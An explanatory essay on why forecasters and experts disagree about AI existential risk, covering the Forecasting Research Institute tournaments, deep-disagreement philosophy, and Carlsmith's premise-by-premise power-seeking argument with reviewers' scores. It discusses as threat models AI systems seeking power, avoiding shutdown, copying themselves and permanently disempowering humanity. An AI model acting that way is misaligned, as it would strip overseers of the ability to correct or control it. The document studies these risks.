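# Finding the worldview assumptions behind disagreements about AI risk

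## The disagreement over AI risk and what would count as explaining it

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A concerned camp puts the chance this century at roughly 10% or more, while a skeptical camp puts it at roughly 1% or less. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had eleven members of each camp work through the question together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and the median skeptic gave 0.12%.

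Unfamiliarity with the arguments for concern may partly explain why some experts are less worried about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. It found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though the idea is central to the case for concern. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Field's abstract gives a lower figure for familiarity, with 21% having heard of it, which does not fit that breakdown. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, but the causation could run either way, since people who are not worried about AI have little reason to read about its risks. The survey's response rate was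 also only about 10%.

Ignorance doesn't explain the 2023 gap well, though. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on that project, and afterwards each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, but the estimates hardly changed.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes this disagreement more surprising. It concerns Bayesian agents, who start with a probability (the prior) and use the rules of probability to revise it as evidence comes in. The revised probability is the posterior. If two such agents have the same prior, and their posteriors and rationality are common knowledge between them (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then their posteriors must be equal. The camps in 2023 had seen each other's numbers and still differed, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the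 Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups whose members can each act alone, singles out the assumption of identical priors as problematic.

People with different priors can keep disagreeing after seeing a lot of evidence, even if they interpret it the same way. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an event after new evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. The concerned forecaster's probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and the skeptic's 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, roughly 200 times lower. If both learn something they agree is ten times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, the concerned forecaster moves to 71% and the skeptic to 1.2%, but their odds are still about 200 times apart. If different priors explain the disagreement, its source is whatever set the starting odds.

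### Five sources of disagreement

People can arrive at different estimates of AI risk for at least five reasons, and different priors are only one of them. The reason matters because the remedies differ. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) pairs disputes over facts with data collection, disputes over definitions with translation, disputes over causes with critical tests, and disputes over values with negotiation or reframing.

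The first possible explanation is that the two sides disagree about facts. In a tournament that the Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, mostly about world events) expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and domain experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard before either date. Time settles factual disagreements like this one, but that may not do much to settle the disagreement about risk, because the two groups often agreed about short-term developments and still disagreed about extinction. Koçak and colleagues, who used language models to analyze arguments about AI made on the Lex Fridman interview podcast, found something similar. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises in opposing arguments on existential risk but only 19% of the root disagreements,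 meaning those that did not follow from some other disagreement.

The camps may also mean different things by "existential catastrophe". If AI systems took control of the world's resources and left a large human population alive, many people would call that an existential catastrophe, but it would not have met the 2023 project's definition. That definition required either extinction or at least a million years with the world economy under $1 trillion a year or the population under one million. To test how much the definition mattered, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The two camps' medians were 32% and 1%, so the ratio between them falls substantially, from about 170 to about 30, but remains large.

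People also differ in their values. Two people who both put the risk at 1% may disagree about slowing AI down because one cares most about future generations and the other about patients whom AI might soon help cure. Strictly, such a difference should affect what people want done but not their probability estimates. One member of the skeptical group in 2023 wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the podcast arguments, values accounted for 11% of root disagreements on existential risk. That count calls for some caution because speakers left over 40% of their value premises unstated, and the language models had to infer them.

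A worldview assumption is a general belief, often unstated, about how the world changes or what counts as evidence. It affects judgments on many questions besides AI. Both camps in 2023 accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. One camp thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was the claim that humans will go on living alongside something smarter than themselves.

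Assumptions like these are easy to classify as something else. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values, with no separate category for worldviews. In their data, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, holds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, holds that existential risks allow no second chance. The models labeled both premises as factual, but no one could simply look up either one, and LeCun's in particular is a view of how history goes. Two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk fell under causal beliefs and forecasts, and worldview assumptions could underlie many of those as well.

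The last source is social. A superforecaster may keep a low estimate because other superforecasters do. The 2023 project found a hint of this. For the median skeptic, the most informative thing to learn by 2030 was whether superforecasters had become more worried, while learning that alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) had changed their minds provided no information. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is plain deference. They think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of strong new evidence. Even so, each camp was deciding in advance whose changes of mind would count as evidence.

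### Deep disagreement

Philosophers call a dispute a deep disagreement when the parties lack shared standards for settling it. Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted in 2005) starts from ordinary argument, which works because the parties share many background beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for resolving their differences. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look in the record book, but if one of them rejects record books in general, they no longer have a shared basis for argument.

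Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between "framework propositions", the commitments within which each side reasons. Heat and stubbornness don't make a disagreement deep. A deep disagreement persists even if both sides are unbiased, consistent and precise, have answered every ordinary criticism, and agree on the facts. For example, people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree on when a fetus has a heartbeat or brain waves and still disagree about its moral status. In the dispute over affirmative action quotas, one side assumes that only individuals have moral claims, while the other assumes that groups can have them too.

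Fogelin then considers the natural remedy, which is to identify the framework propositions and discuss them directly. Every method for finding hidden assumptions does more or less this, and Fogelin thinks it fails. He argues that each proposition behind a deep disagreement comes with a system of others that support it, along with models and habits of thought, so there is no single proposition to test. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such disputes, though he adds that they need not be common.

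Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replied to Fogelin that people mostly reach shared assumptions by arguing and need not have them all at the start. Opponents can expose hidden weaknesses in each other's views, find faults in their own, and do more research, which may bring their views closer over time. Lugg also pointed out that the parties to the abortion and quota debates do argue, some of them very well, and have a great deal in common. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argued that both sides can resolve a disagreement rationally by suspending judgment, even though neither has won. Part of the dispute is over what Fogelin was claiming. Turner and Wright distinguish the modest thesis that argument cannot settle some disputes from the radical thesis that no rational means can.

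Some disagreements may only look deep. In *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, Adams (2005) asks how the parties can tell. This is hard because a dispute that another ten years of evidence will settle can look the same today as one that no evidence will settle.

The dispute over AI risk has features of both. In 2023 the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics distrusted such arguments and preferred to reason from reference classes, the sets of past cases that give a forecaster a starting probability. This disagreement about standards looks like Fogelin's case. But unlike the moral status of a fetus, the question is about an event that will either happen or not, and the camps agreed on some of the evidence that would matter. Both said their estimates would shift depending on whether evaluators found, by 2030, that an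 AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help.

### Three families of method

In structured expert elicitation, researchers follow a fixed procedure to ask many people precisely worded questions, which they usually answer with probabilities. The best-known example on AI risk is the 2022 tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the Institute, reports that 169 forecasters went through four stages. Elicitation is a good way to measure how far apart people's views are. It can also test a suspected cause of the disagreement if researchers ask the same question under different conditions.

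In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If that fivefold difference is typical, disagreement about the speed of progress over the next few years can explain only a small part of a gap of a hundredfold or more. General optimism about AI also looks like a weak explanation. In the same survey, the median superforecaster was slightly more pessimistic than the median expert about smaller disasters. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. The two groups also gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's overall impact on society by 2040 in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update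 Their AI Timelines* (2026).

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work on a joint project, often with a neutral umpire. Each side has to restate the other's view fairly, and the two agree in advance on what evidence would move either of them toward the other. The 2023 project followed this pattern. The method is slow and needs willing participants, and because there are few of them, a few personalities can influence the result.

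The third family, assumption-surfacing methods, is used to identify the beliefs beneath people's stated positions. A facilitator may question a group until its members say aloud what they had taken for granted, or an analyst may work from texts alone. Planners and mediators have used such techniques for decades in fields such as business strategy and environmental conflicts. In causal layered analysis, one such method from futures studies, the analyst examines an issue at four levels, from headline claims down to myth and metaphor. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues also belongs to this family. Its speakers did not have to meet or even agree to take part, but analysts who work only from text cannot ask follow-up questions.

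### Four tests

Any of these methods can easily produce a plausible story about why people disagree. Four tests help to tell whether the story explains anything.

The first test is recognition, meaning that both sides accept the description of their assumptions. A description that only one camp accepts is probably that camp's caricature of the other. Several "skeptics" in the 2023 project objected even to that label, saying they were concerned about AI but thought the worst outcomes less likely than the other group did. Passing this test is weak evidence by itself, because people can accept a flattering account that has little to do with how they reached their estimate.

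A more demanding test is whether an assumption that supposedly drives someone's estimate predicts what will change it. If skeptics distrust long theoretical arguments, for example, a better argument should have little effect on them, but a demonstration should move them. Skeptics in 2023 said they would respond this way, but that is only a forecast of their own behavior, which cannot be tested until a demonstration occurs. An analyst who infers an assumption from a set of answers cannot count those same answers as confirmation, because that would be circular. A worldview assumption should also affect people's views on subjects other than AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts thought extinction from nuclear weapons and biological risks was more likely than superforecasters did, as they did for AI, although the difference was largest for AI. This could reflect a general difference in outlook,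 but it is equally consistent with people coming to fear a danger more because they study it for a living.

The test of repeatability is whether a second analyst, working separately, would find the same assumption. Unstated beliefs make this test hard to pass. In the podcast study, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never voiced. Two language models worked on each task independently, a third made the final decision, and human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments. Despite these safeguards, a different team using different categories might infer different unstated premises. Rosenberg and colleagues present their remarks on worldviews as observations and say that a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of their project. They contrast people who expect slow change with people who expect a break with the past, but this is one team's interpretation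 of the discussions.

Effect, the practical test, is whether bringing the assumption into the open changes the gap or at least makes the debate more productive. It is separate from the other three tests. If Fogelin is right about AI risk, a method could identify the assumptions correctly, to everyone's satisfaction, and leave the estimates unchanged. Lugg would expect some narrowing, though perhaps only after years. Productivity is harder to measure than a gap, and most of the evidence on it comes from the participants themselves. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said that it was complicated. Many in that last group thought the work had clarified when each side's theory holds. They may well be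 right, but people who have spent months on a joint project have some reason to believe it was worthwhile.

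## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources, and tried to persuade each other. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams's write-up of the forecasts on biological risk. Hadshar's write-up reverses these two numbers, apparently by mistake, since it also lists answers from 88 superforecasters.

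The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said that about 500 people applied and that research assistants picked out those with relevant expertise (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

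Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to give reasons for their forecasts throughout, and wrote roughly five million words.

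Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The organizers spent about six months on definitions like these, so confusion over words probably explains little of the disagreement. But like the 2023 project's definition, neither covers a future in which people survive but lose control to AI, so the forecasts of an expert who mainly feared that outcome would understate their worry.

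### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

For the short-run questions, the organizers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. In one common version, the penalty is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

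This doesn't work for a question about 2100, since few people will think harder for a small payment due in 78 years. Even if someone could pay promptly, the scoring rule would barely separate the two groups. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 0.38%. A forecaster who says 3% has an expected penalty only about 0.0007 higher than one who says 0.38%, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The organizers instead used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends for subjects where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They earned rewards for the predictions but not directly for the accuracy of their own estimates, which were the headline figures.

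The method relies on the idea that if a group is well informed and you can't see its answers, your best guess at those answers should be close to your best guess at the truth. The choice of group matters, because someone guessing a random passer-by's answer to a hard question might just say 50%. Karger and collaborators tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with checkable answers. A third of them had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. It is unknown whether this result holds for events 78 years away.

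Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median AI expert in the top fifth of scorers put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are more accurate, partly because that top fifth contained only five AI experts. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may know each other's opinions better without knowing more about the future.

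The organizers rewarded persuasion more simply, with cash prizes for the people whose comments and explanations team members voted most useful.

### The gap on AI and on other risks

The median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament, as Hadshar reports them, were:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
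| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The relative gap on extinction shrinks with later deadlines, from 200-fold for 2030 to about 37-fold for 2050 and about eightfold for 2100. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous, although ratios between numbers as small as 0.0001% and 0.02% may not mean much.

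Whether AI stands out from other risks depends on how one measures the gap between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which leaves biological risk in between. But the nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at about 0.5% and the superforecasters put it at about 0.07%, a ratio of about seven, which is nearly as large as for AI. The biological estimates are harder to compare because the organizers left pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them in a single survey afterwards. They did this because some funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In that survey, superforecasters gave a combined 0.012% chance of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens.

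The groups did agree about natural dangers such as asteroids and solar flares, which both gave about a 0.004% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Karger concluded that experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything. Both groups could start from a long physical record when estimating the rate of asteroid impacts. No such record exists for AI or nuclear extinction, and the experts' estimates of those risks were seven or eight times the superforecasters'.

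The experts and superforecasters differed modestly on AI's future capabilities. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The experts thought AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. The groups disagreed far more about how such systems would affect the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

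A survey after the tournament helps show how much of the risk gap comes from these expectations. Among respondents, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 had been 2% for AI experts and 0.225% for superforecasters, a ninefold gap. Hadshar reports that when the organizers asked them to assume that AI could fully substitute for human labor by 2070, the medians rose to 6% and 1%, a sixfold gap. When they were asked to assume instead that annual growth had passed 15% by then, the medians were 3% and 1%, a threefold gap. Only about 23 AI experts answered, and it's odd that they considered the first scenario twice as dangerous as the second. Still, if these answers are even roughly right, the groups disagree less about when capable AI will arrive than about whether it will then transform the world.

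Despite this gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 more researchers on reducing existential risk. The one exception was that superforecasters, after the tournament, put nuclear risk first when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts.

### Why so few participants changed their minds

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Almost all of the change came from the experts, and the superforecasters ended slightly lower than they began rather than moving toward the experts.

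Even the experts' change in forecasts may not have been due to persuasion. Karger warned that news during those months could have reassured them, and that the usual test of statistical significance assumes independent forecasts, which people arguing in teams don't give. Dropout is a further problem, since about 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought the people who left would mostly not have changed their views anyway, but this is hard to check because they had stopped answering questions.

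Several participants blamed the format. One recalled in the comments on the Institute's announcement that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, the participant added, and their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that written comment threads could handle questions this complicated. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, agreed that the quality varied, with some exchanges excellent and others childish, but said one can make the same complaint about any study of busy experts.

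Low engagement probably reduced persuasion, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation. The Institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. The organizers also tested this explanation directly in their 2023 follow-up project, where participants discussed only AI, and much more intensively, but their estimates barely changed.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favor a psychological explanation. They argue that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely when they couldn't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

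The second finding does suggest bias, but one would also expect the first from someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only after it becomes much more capable. Both findings concern the worried participants, so neither explains why the superforecasters kept their low estimates.

Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris an exchange that points to a different obstacle. An expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The two argued without making progress. More hours of discussion would not obviously have helped, because they disagreed about whether a careful thinker's judgment should count at all.

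The numbers themselves may also be unreliable. The organizers surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the tournament's two groups. When the organizers showed these people the known odds of several rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. The organizers later removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest odds still on it, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific number.

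At the time of the interview, the organizers had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, and many of the experts already had settled views, so the effect would probably be smaller than in the public survey. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

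By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organizers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

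| Measure | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the olympiad standard in July 2025, five years before the experts' median date and ten years before the superforecasters'.

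The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both expected faster change in their own field than the superforecasters did.

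Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who habitually expects continuity will score well on such questions but badly on the few where there is an abrupt change. The two sides on AI risk disagree about which kind of question extinction is, so a good average score is weak evidence about which side is right.

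The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-run estimates to trust, which is what the organizers had hoped to learn from it. There could still be a link between accuracy about AI in particular and concern about it, because the accuracy scores also cover climate and weapons. The group-level results hint at such a link, since the AI experts were both more worried and less surprised by the benchmarks.

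But comparing individuals may reveal little. Before the results came in, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. If both groups expected roughly the same things over the next few years, what happens in those years can't show which group is right about 2100.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and some of them should separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

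### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The Institute chose its experts more systematically for this project. The 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress over the following years, though the superforecasters expected slightly less. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers also gave similar answers.

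Individuals still disagreed a great deal. On questions where panelists could express uncertainty, differences between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the rest. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

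By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had moved closer together on AI's likely impact. In 2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate that impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half.

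The superforecasters had come to expect slightly earlier dates than the experts. Their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expected AI to be able to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

After months of argument in the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was slightly lower than before. On the panel, nine months of events shifted the superforecasters' expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts'. One would expect this from people who give little weight to arguments but respond to results, although the questions were different and the shift was small.

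These results don't show that the disagreement over risk has gone. The groups were also fairly close on capabilities in 2022, yet they differed eightfold on extinction. Their agreement about AI's overall impact is more notable, because in 2022 they disagreed sharply about its economic effects. But a technology can be as important as electricity without being deadly, and in 2026 a larger share of superforecasters (69.8%) than of experts (57.5%) expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

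Some of the apparent convergence may also come from surveying different experts. AI had advanced faster than the 2022 experts expected. Yet in the Institute's separate 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below the 2022 figure of 12%, even assuming rapid progress. So at least some of the original gap probably reflected which experts had signed up.

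### Risk estimates that rise and fall together

Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which is the tournament's best evidence for an underlying worldview. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that participants might differ in how fragile or resilient they think the world is. Such a belief would be a worldview assumption because it would shape someone's view of a pandemic as much as their view of AI.

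Karger also saw other explanations. Some people may just be more pessimistic than others. Or the risks may be connected, because advances in AI could make engineered pathogens or nuclear war more likely, so a single belief about AI would raise all three estimates. The public survey suggests that people may also use small numbers out of habit, writing 1% whenever they mean "unlikely". To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the belief separately, for instance by asking people how well societies recover from shocks before mentioning AI, and then check whether the answers predict their risk estimates.

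The participants gave many written reasons, but these are less helpful than one might expect. Research assistants condensed them into themes, and Karger cautioned that the result is shaped by the organizers' understanding of the debate. The discussion of AI was mostly about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time and whether they would have a plausible way to kill everyone.

On the second theme, skeptical participants argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants replied that there are many possible methods, that an AI might improve itself until new ones became available, and that it might need to succeed only once.

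Both sides could understand all of this and still disagree, because each argument can change a forecast a lot or hardly at all. A participant who wrote a page about remote populations and then entered 0.4% might have entered 0.5% without that argument, or 5%. Nobody can tell how much an argument mattered from only a final probability and a list of reasons.

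## Scoring one argument premise by premise: Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

Asking people for a probability on each step of an argument, not only on its conclusion, can show how much each step matters to them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns a probability to each step of what Carlsmith regards as the core argument for concern about AI. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and it later published reviews by people who had scored the same steps.

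### Six premises and their product

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith asks whether they will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines this as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach. His definition can include a permanent loss of control to AI without mass death, unlike the definitions in the 2022 tournament.

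| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 21% |
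| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimates each probability assuming that the premises above it are true. The 40% for alignment difficulty, for example, is an estimate for a world in which people can build these systems and have strong reasons to. This lets Carlsmith multiply the numbers, since the probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

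Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very hard because developers select systems by how they behave in training and don't directly control the systems' objectives. He is much less sure that the systems would misbehave in the situations they actually meet, and he expects testing to catch many problems. He gives disempowerment only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

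Carlsmith doesn't treat the 5% as firm. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

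### The published reviews

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews. Four came from philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Six came from people who were working on AI risk or had written about it: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other two came from an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team and an anonymous academic computer scientist.

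The reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), a ratio of almost four million. The median was about 3%, not far from Carlsmith's own figure.

Reviewers with similar totals could hold very different views. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both reached a total of 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. A survey of totals alone would have grouped them together, yet news that such systems had arrived should alarm Wallace far more than the engineer.

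The reviewers' scores ranged most widely on catastrophe (from under 0.1% to 100%), disempowerment (from well under 1% to 95%) and alignment difficulty (from 0.1% to 90%). But the lowest scores on all three came from Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread the premise on catastrophe. Without those two reviewers, the widest relative differences were on timelines and high-impact failures, where the highest score was about nine times the lowest. Thorstad asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking. Thorstad's later paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to the mathematical results that some people cite for this claim.

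Garfinkel and Kokotajlo make a better worked example, because they were far apart but neither gave a near-zero score to any premise:

| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 30% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| High-impact failures | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 1.3 |
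| Product | 0.4% | 44% | 108 |

Multiplying the six ratios gives the overall ratio of 108. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, alignment difficulty makes up 34% of the gap, disempowerment 25% and timelines 20%. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI systems that don't seek power, and expected AI systems to arrive later than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030.

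The effect of a premise on the overall probability, in percentage points, depends on whose estimate of it changes. If Garfinkel had accepted Kokotajlo's 75% for alignment difficulty, his overall probability would have risen from 0.4% to 2%. If Kokotajlo had accepted Garfinkel's 15%, his overall probability would have fallen from 44% to 9%.

The premises don't explain the whole gap, however. Kokotajlo's stated total was 65%, not 44%. He worried that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an answer, and argued for giving some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself.

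Much of the disagreement about the later premises was over warning shots, meaning smaller AI failures that alert people to the danger in time. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares predicted that society would waste any it got. He pointed to COVID-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bet that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide end to risky virus research. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but answered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage than COVID-19 and still led to cuts in nuclear power. They were arguing about how societies respond to disasters more than about AI, and that is a worldview assumption, in the sense used so far, that affects several premises at once.

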